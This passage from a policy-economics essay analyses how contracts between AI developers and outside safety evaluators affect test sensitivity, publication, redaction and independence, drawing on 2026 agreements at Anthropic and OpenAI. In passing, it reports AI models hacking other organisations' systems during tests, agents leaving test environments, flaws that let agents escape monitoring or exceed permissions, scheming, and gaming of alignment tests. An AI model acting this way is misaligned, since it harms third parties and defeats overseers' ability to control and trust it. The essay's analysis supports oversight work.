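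The main weakness of a clause based on either set of levels is that neither set has a measured sensitivity. If AL1 gave s = 0.6 and AL2 gave s = 0.8, a contract that guaranteed AL2 would still leave the evaluator with a loss of 5.7 in Case B. A contract could instead require the evaluator to find a set share of planted faults, the same measure a funder could use for accuracy pay. To show with 95% confidence that s is above 0.895, an evaluator would have to find 28 out of 28 planted faults, assuming the faults are independent and as hard to find as real ones.

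A quality clause should also protect the evaluator's methods. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to choose their own measures and criteria for success, and recommend registering these before the results are known. They also want companies to promise not to train models on the test questions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that companies should promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed scope, because fear of a lawsuit could lead evaluators to test less or soften their conclusions. It also warns that a developer that chooses when studies happen may commission one only when it expects a good result.

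The developer may also cut access partway through a test. Suppose an evaluator in Case B plans a test with s = 0.95 but loses so much access that s falls to 0.6. If it still issues a clear result, its payoff falls from 3.3 to −17.7. The contract should therefore let the evaluator decline to reach a conclusion and prevent the developer from presenting an unfinished study as a pass. Brundage and colleagues go further, saying that auditors should, like financial auditors, draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. Charnock and colleagues' terms for embedded work would make access the default and require the developer to give the evaluator a specific reason for any refusal.

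Such guarantees may delay a release, and the model may change so much during a 20-day study that the results no longer apply to the version on sale. Sharing the probabilities behind a model's answers can also reveal details of its size and design. Working on site reduces the risk of leaks because the evaluator can use the company's own devices and take little material away.

### Publication and the meaning of silence

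Publication terms determine who besides the developer can act on a result. A developer would sometimes publish voluntarily, because outsiders would assume the worst if it stayed silent. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller whose box may hold up to 100 apples. The seller may keep quiet about the number but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", they conclude that it holds exactly six. The seller therefore does best to reveal the true number.

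*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but not misstate them. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes that withheld facts are very unfavourable, so the salesman reveals everything.

Both arguments require outsiders to know that the seller has the information. Suppose that in Case A the developer wants to sell even flagged models, and customers buy only if they think the probability of danger is at most 20%. The developer publishes results that clear the model and hides results that flag it. When the developer publishes nothing, customers' conclusions depend on how likely they think it is that a test took place.

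| Probability that a test took place | Probability of danger, given silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 10% | 11% |

When a developer reports no test result, customers refuse to buy only if they think there is more than about a 68% chance that a test took place. A developer that can secretly run a test or cancel a study can therefore hide a flag and still make the sale. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar problem with tests that are sometimes inconclusive. Sellers who know their product is poor stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them from sellers whose tests were inconclusive.

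A public notice at the start of every study would remove the uncertainty about whether a test took place. It would not help with customers who don't ask why the result is missing, and it might even reassure them.

If compulsory publication led three developers in ten to refuse testing in Case A, the evaluator would lose about 4.5 per model. The requirement also gives developers less reason to commission tests for marketing, because they can no longer hide bad results, and the sales lost after bad results may cancel out those gained after good ones.

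### Redaction and exit clauses

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months for embedded assessments. Under their proposal, the developer could correct factual errors and remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would have the final say over the text and state whether any deletion affected the conclusions.

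A contract could also include an *exit clause*, which would let the developer block publication of the findings. The public would still learn the study's purpose and dates. The developer would receive the findings either way, so if it heeds them, the test is still worth 15.1 to the evaluator in Case A.

An exit clause is much less harmful than secrecy because outsiders know that the study took place. If developers in Case A blocked every flag and published every clear result, a blocked report would imply a 47% chance of danger, and customers would not buy. But developers might also block favourable reports, perhaps to protect trade secrets. If they blocked one clear result in ten, the probability of danger after a blocked report would fall to 32%. If they blocked more than about a third of clear results, it would fall below 20%, and customers would buy flagged models.

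Redaction rights therefore weaken the case for an exit clause. A developer that can already remove sensitive details doesn't need an exit clause to protect its secrets, and it has little innocent reason to block the conclusion. It might still want the clause to avoid embarrassment, and including one may be worthwhile in Case A if it persuades a reluctant developer to accept a study. But the developer could threaten to block a report to get milder wording, which would make even the published reports less reliable.

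Charnock and colleagues accept that an exit clause could encourage developers to take part, but they leave it out of their recommended terms and argue for guarantees that developers cannot block findings. They also warn that a notice saying only that a study took place could create a false sense of security. One compromise would let the developer block the detailed report but not a one-line verdict agreed in advance, such as whether the model passed.

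### Payment and independence

Terms on payment and independence keep the evaluator's incentives from lowering the test's sensitivity. Suppose an evaluator reports one in four flagged results as clear to please its client. Sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the false alarm rate falls from 0.1 to 0.075. In Case A, the test's value to an outside funder with the usual evaluator's payoffs drops from 15.1 to about 11.3. In Case B, the funder's loss grows from 5.7 to about 17.5.

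Brundage et al. and Charnock et al. agree that an evaluator's fee should not depend on its findings. Brundage et al. add that this is not enough, because an evaluator that hopes for future work can still have an incentive to hide a flag, as in the earlier example. A fixed, non-renewable term would remove that incentive, but the evaluator might still want a reputation for leniency among other developers.

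Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other industries often limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Few companies build the most advanced models, so an AI evaluator might find those limits hard to meet.

Rotation replaces the evaluator before it grows too close to the company. But each new team has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and there may not be enough qualified teams. Rotation also does little by itself, because the old audit system in Gujarat required it and false reports were still routine. Where rotation isn't practical, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests having colleagues who don't work inside the developer review the findings periodically.

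A cooling-off period discourages evaluators from softening a report in the hope of a job with the company they are studying. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they have supervised. If a cooling-off period also covers the developer's competitors, it protects trade secrets, and an evaluator may then be less likely to leak them than an employee who can move directly to a rival. But such restrictions make evaluators harder to recruit, and many people with the right skills already have ties to AI companies. Charnock and colleagues therefore put more weight on disclosing and managing conflicts of interest than on banning everyone who has one.

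### Paying for a second inspection

A funder can also pay someone else to inspect an evaluator's work. In *Clause for Concern*, Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues study a general version of this arrangement, in which a client hires a contractor whose effort it cannot see. The client gets a rough signal of quality for free and can pay for an inspection. Before the work starts, it commits to a rule for when it will inspect and what it will pay the contractor after each result. For example, a company that buys code from an AI service can check for free whether the code compiles, or pay a programmer to review it.

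In one of their examples, good work costs the contractor 1 and is worth 2 to the client, while bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The free signal is uninformative, and an inspection costs 1. To get good work, the client has to pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the contractor. This leaves the client with nothing, although the work creates a surplus of 1 before the cost of inspection.

The client can keep more by inspecting at random. It could inspect one job in ten and pay 10 whenever the inspection finds good work. The contractor still expects to earn 1, but inspections now cost the client only 0.1 per job on average, so it keeps 0.9. If it inspected one job in a hundred and paid 100, it would keep 0.99. Rarer inspections with larger payments always leave the client slightly better off, so there is no best contract. Garbuz and colleagues show that a best contract exists again if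 the client cannot commit to how often it will inspect, or if an inspected job can never earn more than an uninspected one. Under the second condition, the client in this example again keeps 0.

This economic model fits less well when an outside evaluator tests an AI developer's system. The evaluator does not normally pay the developer, so it has no payment to withhold. It tests whether the system is dangerous, not how hard someone worked, and the developer decides what to do with the result. The economic model fits better when a funder hires an evaluator and sometimes pays a second team to repeat the study, as the researchers in Gujarat did with a random 20% of readings.

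In the model, a few repeat studies with a large bonus for confirmed results could cost such a funder less than repeating every study. But the model assumes that the contractor cares only about average income, and a small nonprofit could not pay its staff out of a bonus it receives one time in a hundred. The funder would also pay the bonus for a wrong result if the second team had the same blind spots as the first and missed the same problems.

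## Agreements between evaluators and developers in 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that year. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and made these embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic, et l'entreprise ne pourra pas les faire taire*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

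Publication was harder to settle than access. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had promised them editorial independence. Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not apply to all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

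The main published terms are these:

| Agreement | Access | Time | Publication and redaction | Staff and payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | From October 2026 | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can object publicly | Six METR employees; METR takes no fee |
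| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August 2026 risk report | One review | Anthropic must approve publication | — |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods | Four months | Two public reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Six Apollo employees; OpenAI selects which of its staff they may interview |
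| METR at OpenAI | Model versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | OpenAI can redact confidential information; METR can disclose major redactions | METR takes no fee |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and safety documents | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI; Transluce can disclose redactions that affect its conclusions | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff; no fee, but OpenAI pays for computing |
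| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (pilot) | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Full report private, short summary public; evaluators could not disclose redactions | One researcher from each organisation |

None of these published terms obliges the developer to delay, restrict or withdraw a model because of a finding.

### Anthropic's three tiers

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Anthropic has placed METR in the top tier, which combines similar publication rights with employee-like access.

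Six METR staff have desks, hardware and access to internal tools at Anthropic. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. This may be worth more than any single document, because an employee can mention a problem that the evaluators did not know to look for. In return, the six sign confidentiality agreements and do not share their work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds details of model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share them when a question of risk depends on them.

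SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, had already published a pilot review of an earlier risk report. Anthropic says it will consider wider access and publication rights once the current review is finished. Anthropic can block publication of the current review, but it has announced that the review is under way, so readers would at least notice if nothing appeared.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) specifies that evaluators need to be independent, which means they should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, but it accepts free access and tokens (units of model use) from AI companies, which it also uses for its own research and engineering, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. These free resources are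 a weaker tie than a fee, but a developer could still withdraw them.

Anthropic pays Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to evaluate Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Losing one client would probably hurt a large consultancy less than a small specialist firm, but the developer still chooses and pays the evaluator, as plants chose and paid their auditors under the old system in Gujarat.

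### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They cover four organisations with quite different jobs.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against the people who oversee them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions to examine: whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo will find that promise hard to check because it cannot see what OpenAI leaves out.

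Under an unusual clause, Apollo cannot publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The terms appear in a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), with a focus on failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

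Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The assessment will last six weeks, well over the minimum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend, even allowing for the holidays. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report which requests for further access OpenAI approved and refused. A second assessment of about eight weeks is due in early 2027, and OpenAI intends it to include information on how test results inform release decisions. That would be among the most useful information in any of these agreements for an evaluator trying to work out the developer's decision rule.

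Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make improvements, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Such findings have a good chance of changing what the developer does, but, as Mowshowitz remarks, the arrangement looks more like contract work than an outside check. He also relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

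These studies follow a company's activities over weeks or months instead of testing one model before its release. METR had tried a similar approach earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies shared their most capable internal models with METR, which planned to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of what the companies were releasing. Such studies therefore mostly bear on decisions about how a company trains, monitors and uses its models internally.

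### Access short of the September promise

Several AI safety researchers objected that OpenAI's terms were far from employee-like. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out an evaluator's blind spots. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

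Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises come from the announcements. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

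Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the announcement a retreat from Altman's promise and argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They are not neutral, but they had worked closely on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident and knew how such access works in practice. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised.

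OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and they can use a process to obtain statements about things they have learned informally.

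The critics are right that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. But OpenAI admitted these assessors voluntarily, and Mowshowitz welcomes its choice of partners, though he maintains that the promise remains unmet. He also notes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

A narrow scope lowers a test's sensitivity. Suppose the usual test in the running example (s = 0.8, f = 0.1) can no longer examine the areas where 40% of dangerous models would show signs of danger. It then flags those models only as often as safe ones, and overall sensitivity falls to 0.52. In Case A, the test's value to the evaluator drops from 15.1 to 9.5. In Case B, the evaluator's loss from the test grows from 5.7 to 22.5, because the developer still finds a clear result just reassuring enough to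 deploy.

### What happened to earlier findings

Two studies at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show how such terms work in practice. In the first, METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident. They had planned to spend two days at the company, but the work took six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to Mother Jones, the researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

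The evaluators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that apart from these changes and OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is direct evidence that an evaluator with no fee at stake can still feel pressure to keep its access, though it does not show that the pressure changed any conclusion.

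In the second study, the pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several ways agents could escape monitoring or exceed their permissions. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers worked under escort on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

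The developer evidently paid attention, so the chance of being heeded was well above zero here. But a developer can heed a finding without fixing the problem. Suppose that in Case A the developer patches every flagged model and then releases it, and that a patch makes a dangerous model safe with probability q. A flagged model has a 47% chance of being dangerous, so after the patch the chance is 47% × (1 − q). The developer is willing to release once q reaches about 58%, but the evaluator would want it to be about 90%.

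If q is 70%, the test's value to the evaluator falls from 15.1 to about 11.8, because some of the patched models are still dangerous. Repeating the usual test on each patched model would raise the value to about 15.5, before subtracting the cost of the repeat, if the errors in the two tests are independent. An agreement that gives evaluators a few days to return and check the patches could therefore be worthwhile. The pilot's published terms did not give METR and Redwood this right.

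### Reasons for secrecy

AI companies have reasonable grounds for keeping some evidence private. Details of a weak safeguard could help an attacker, and details of training or computing power are valuable to competitors. The companies also fear that evaluators embedded in one company could carry its secrets to another. The Indian Express reports that the measures under discussion in October included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

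Secrecy is hardest to judge when the same fact is both commercially valuable and central to the risk. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI was probably responsible for much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

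Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would have shown others how to speed up AI research, worsening the risk METR was studying. This is a good argument if faster AI research is the danger. It is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material the argument covers.

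Redaction reduces what everyone except the developer learns from an evaluation. Suppose that in Case A readers trust a heavily redacted report so little that they treat half of its results as coin tosses. After a flag, they would put the probability of danger at 19.4%, so customers who buy at anything up to 20% would still buy. After a clear result, they would put it at 5.3%, so a regulator with the evaluator's threshold of 4.8% would still object.

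Redaction terms have been improving, though unevenly. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In the November study, METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish described that study as separate from the embedded evaluators. Under METR's October agreement, Anthropic can redact only narrow categories fixed in advance.

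A better answer to the developers' concerns is to show the full report to someone who can keep it confidential and act on it. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also bring the committee disputes over access or redaction. This avoids the trade secret problem. However, the committee belongs to a foundation linked to the company, so a government body would be more independent.

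### Does anything bind deployment?

The evaluation agreements leave the release decision to the developer, but developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies on what they will do when a model reaches a certain level of danger. A framework can work like a decision clause that the developer writes for itself.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to an agreement that ties deployment to an evaluator's findings. That version requires a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An outside test that showed High capability would therefore have a definite consequence, but OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the level and whether the safeguards are sufficient,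 and it can rewrite the framework.

Anthropic's history shows how such a commitment can weaken. In October 2024 the company pledged to delay releasing any model that came close to certain dangerous abilities until it could contain the risk, as Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* reported at the time. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that the third version of its policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses this criticism and reports Amodei's answer that the company had taken costly steps anyway, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering biology questions aggressively. Those steps are evidence of caution, but a rule that the developer cannot easily drop would tell an evaluator more about how it will respond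 to a flag.

Even a firm rule depends on someone deciding when it applies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own account of where it stood. METR could dispute Anthropic's reading of its own rule, which is a real gain, but could not make the rule take effect.

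The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September, adds political pressure on developers. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, and companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is one page long and sets no rules for how the reviews should work and no minimum standard for their quality. OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The deadline can lead to earlier evaluations, but it also gives companies that have delayed a reason to accept whichever evaluator is available.

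The European Commission has stronger powers. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since the 2nd of that month, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore act on a problem that an evaluator flagged and the developer ignored. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over AI agents that had left their test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts such testing as research. If they are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest over unreleased models, which several of the embedded evaluators are there to study.

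### How good are these terms for the evaluator?

The clearest improvement is that evaluators have more access and more time. They now get six weeks or four months inside a company, whereas outside testers often had only a few days before. This should reduce both kinds of error, though nobody knows by how much. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training has taught a model to game them. If so, even METR's access at Anthropic does not guarantee the sensitivity of about 0.9 that the evaluator needs in Case B.

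The evaluators' independence is only partly secure. METR and Transluce take no fees from the companies for this work, and most of the evaluators can disclose important limits on what they publish. But the companies still choose who evaluates them and can decline to renew an agreement. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR's terms at Anthropic partly meet the first two demands, while OpenAI's terms provide less access.

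An embedded evaluator can do some good even though the company has no duty to act on its findings. The evaluator mostly studies models that the company is already training or using internally, and the company would carry on without the study, so the situation is closer to Case A than to Case B. Finding a problem can lead to a repair or a pause, while finding none mostly leaves things as they were. The evaluator therefore needs only a reasonable chance that the company will respond, and OpenAI's patches after the summer pilot suggest there is one. False reassurance becomes a danger again if the company later uses the absence of findings to justify a public release or to give its AI agents more freedom, so an evaluator should ask for a decision clause covering those steps in particular.

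### Independent verification organisations

The nonprofit Fathom says AI companies control the conditions under which outsiders examine them, and it proposes to change who sets those conditions. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, similarly told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that without standards, companies control the access evaluators depend on, and that evaluators know this access involves trade-offs.

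Under the proposal, a government would license *independent verification organisations*, private bodies with the expertise to check AI systems against publicly agreed goals. Developers would volunteer for verification, and the government could withdraw the licence of a body that did its job badly. An evaluator would have to satisfy the licensing authority as well as its client, and a developer could not set the conditions of each study alone. Licensing would also give evaluators a common minimum standard to insist on, which they lack when each negotiates separately.

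If developers could choose their verifier from among licensed bodies, those bodies might compete to be lenient, and the authority would need something like Gujarat's repeat measurements to catch them. Some versions of the proposal also encourage developers to take part by giving verified developers some protection against lawsuits. This protection could do harm when the test is weak. Suppose that in Case B verification reduces the developer's loss from a dangerous release from 40 to 30, which raises its deployment threshold from 20% to 25%. With a test that has s = 0.4 and f = 0.1, which would not have changed the developer's decision before, the developer now releases every model that passes, and the evaluator loses 29.7. A government that offers such protection should therefore make it depend on how many dangerous models the verifier's tests can be shown to catch.
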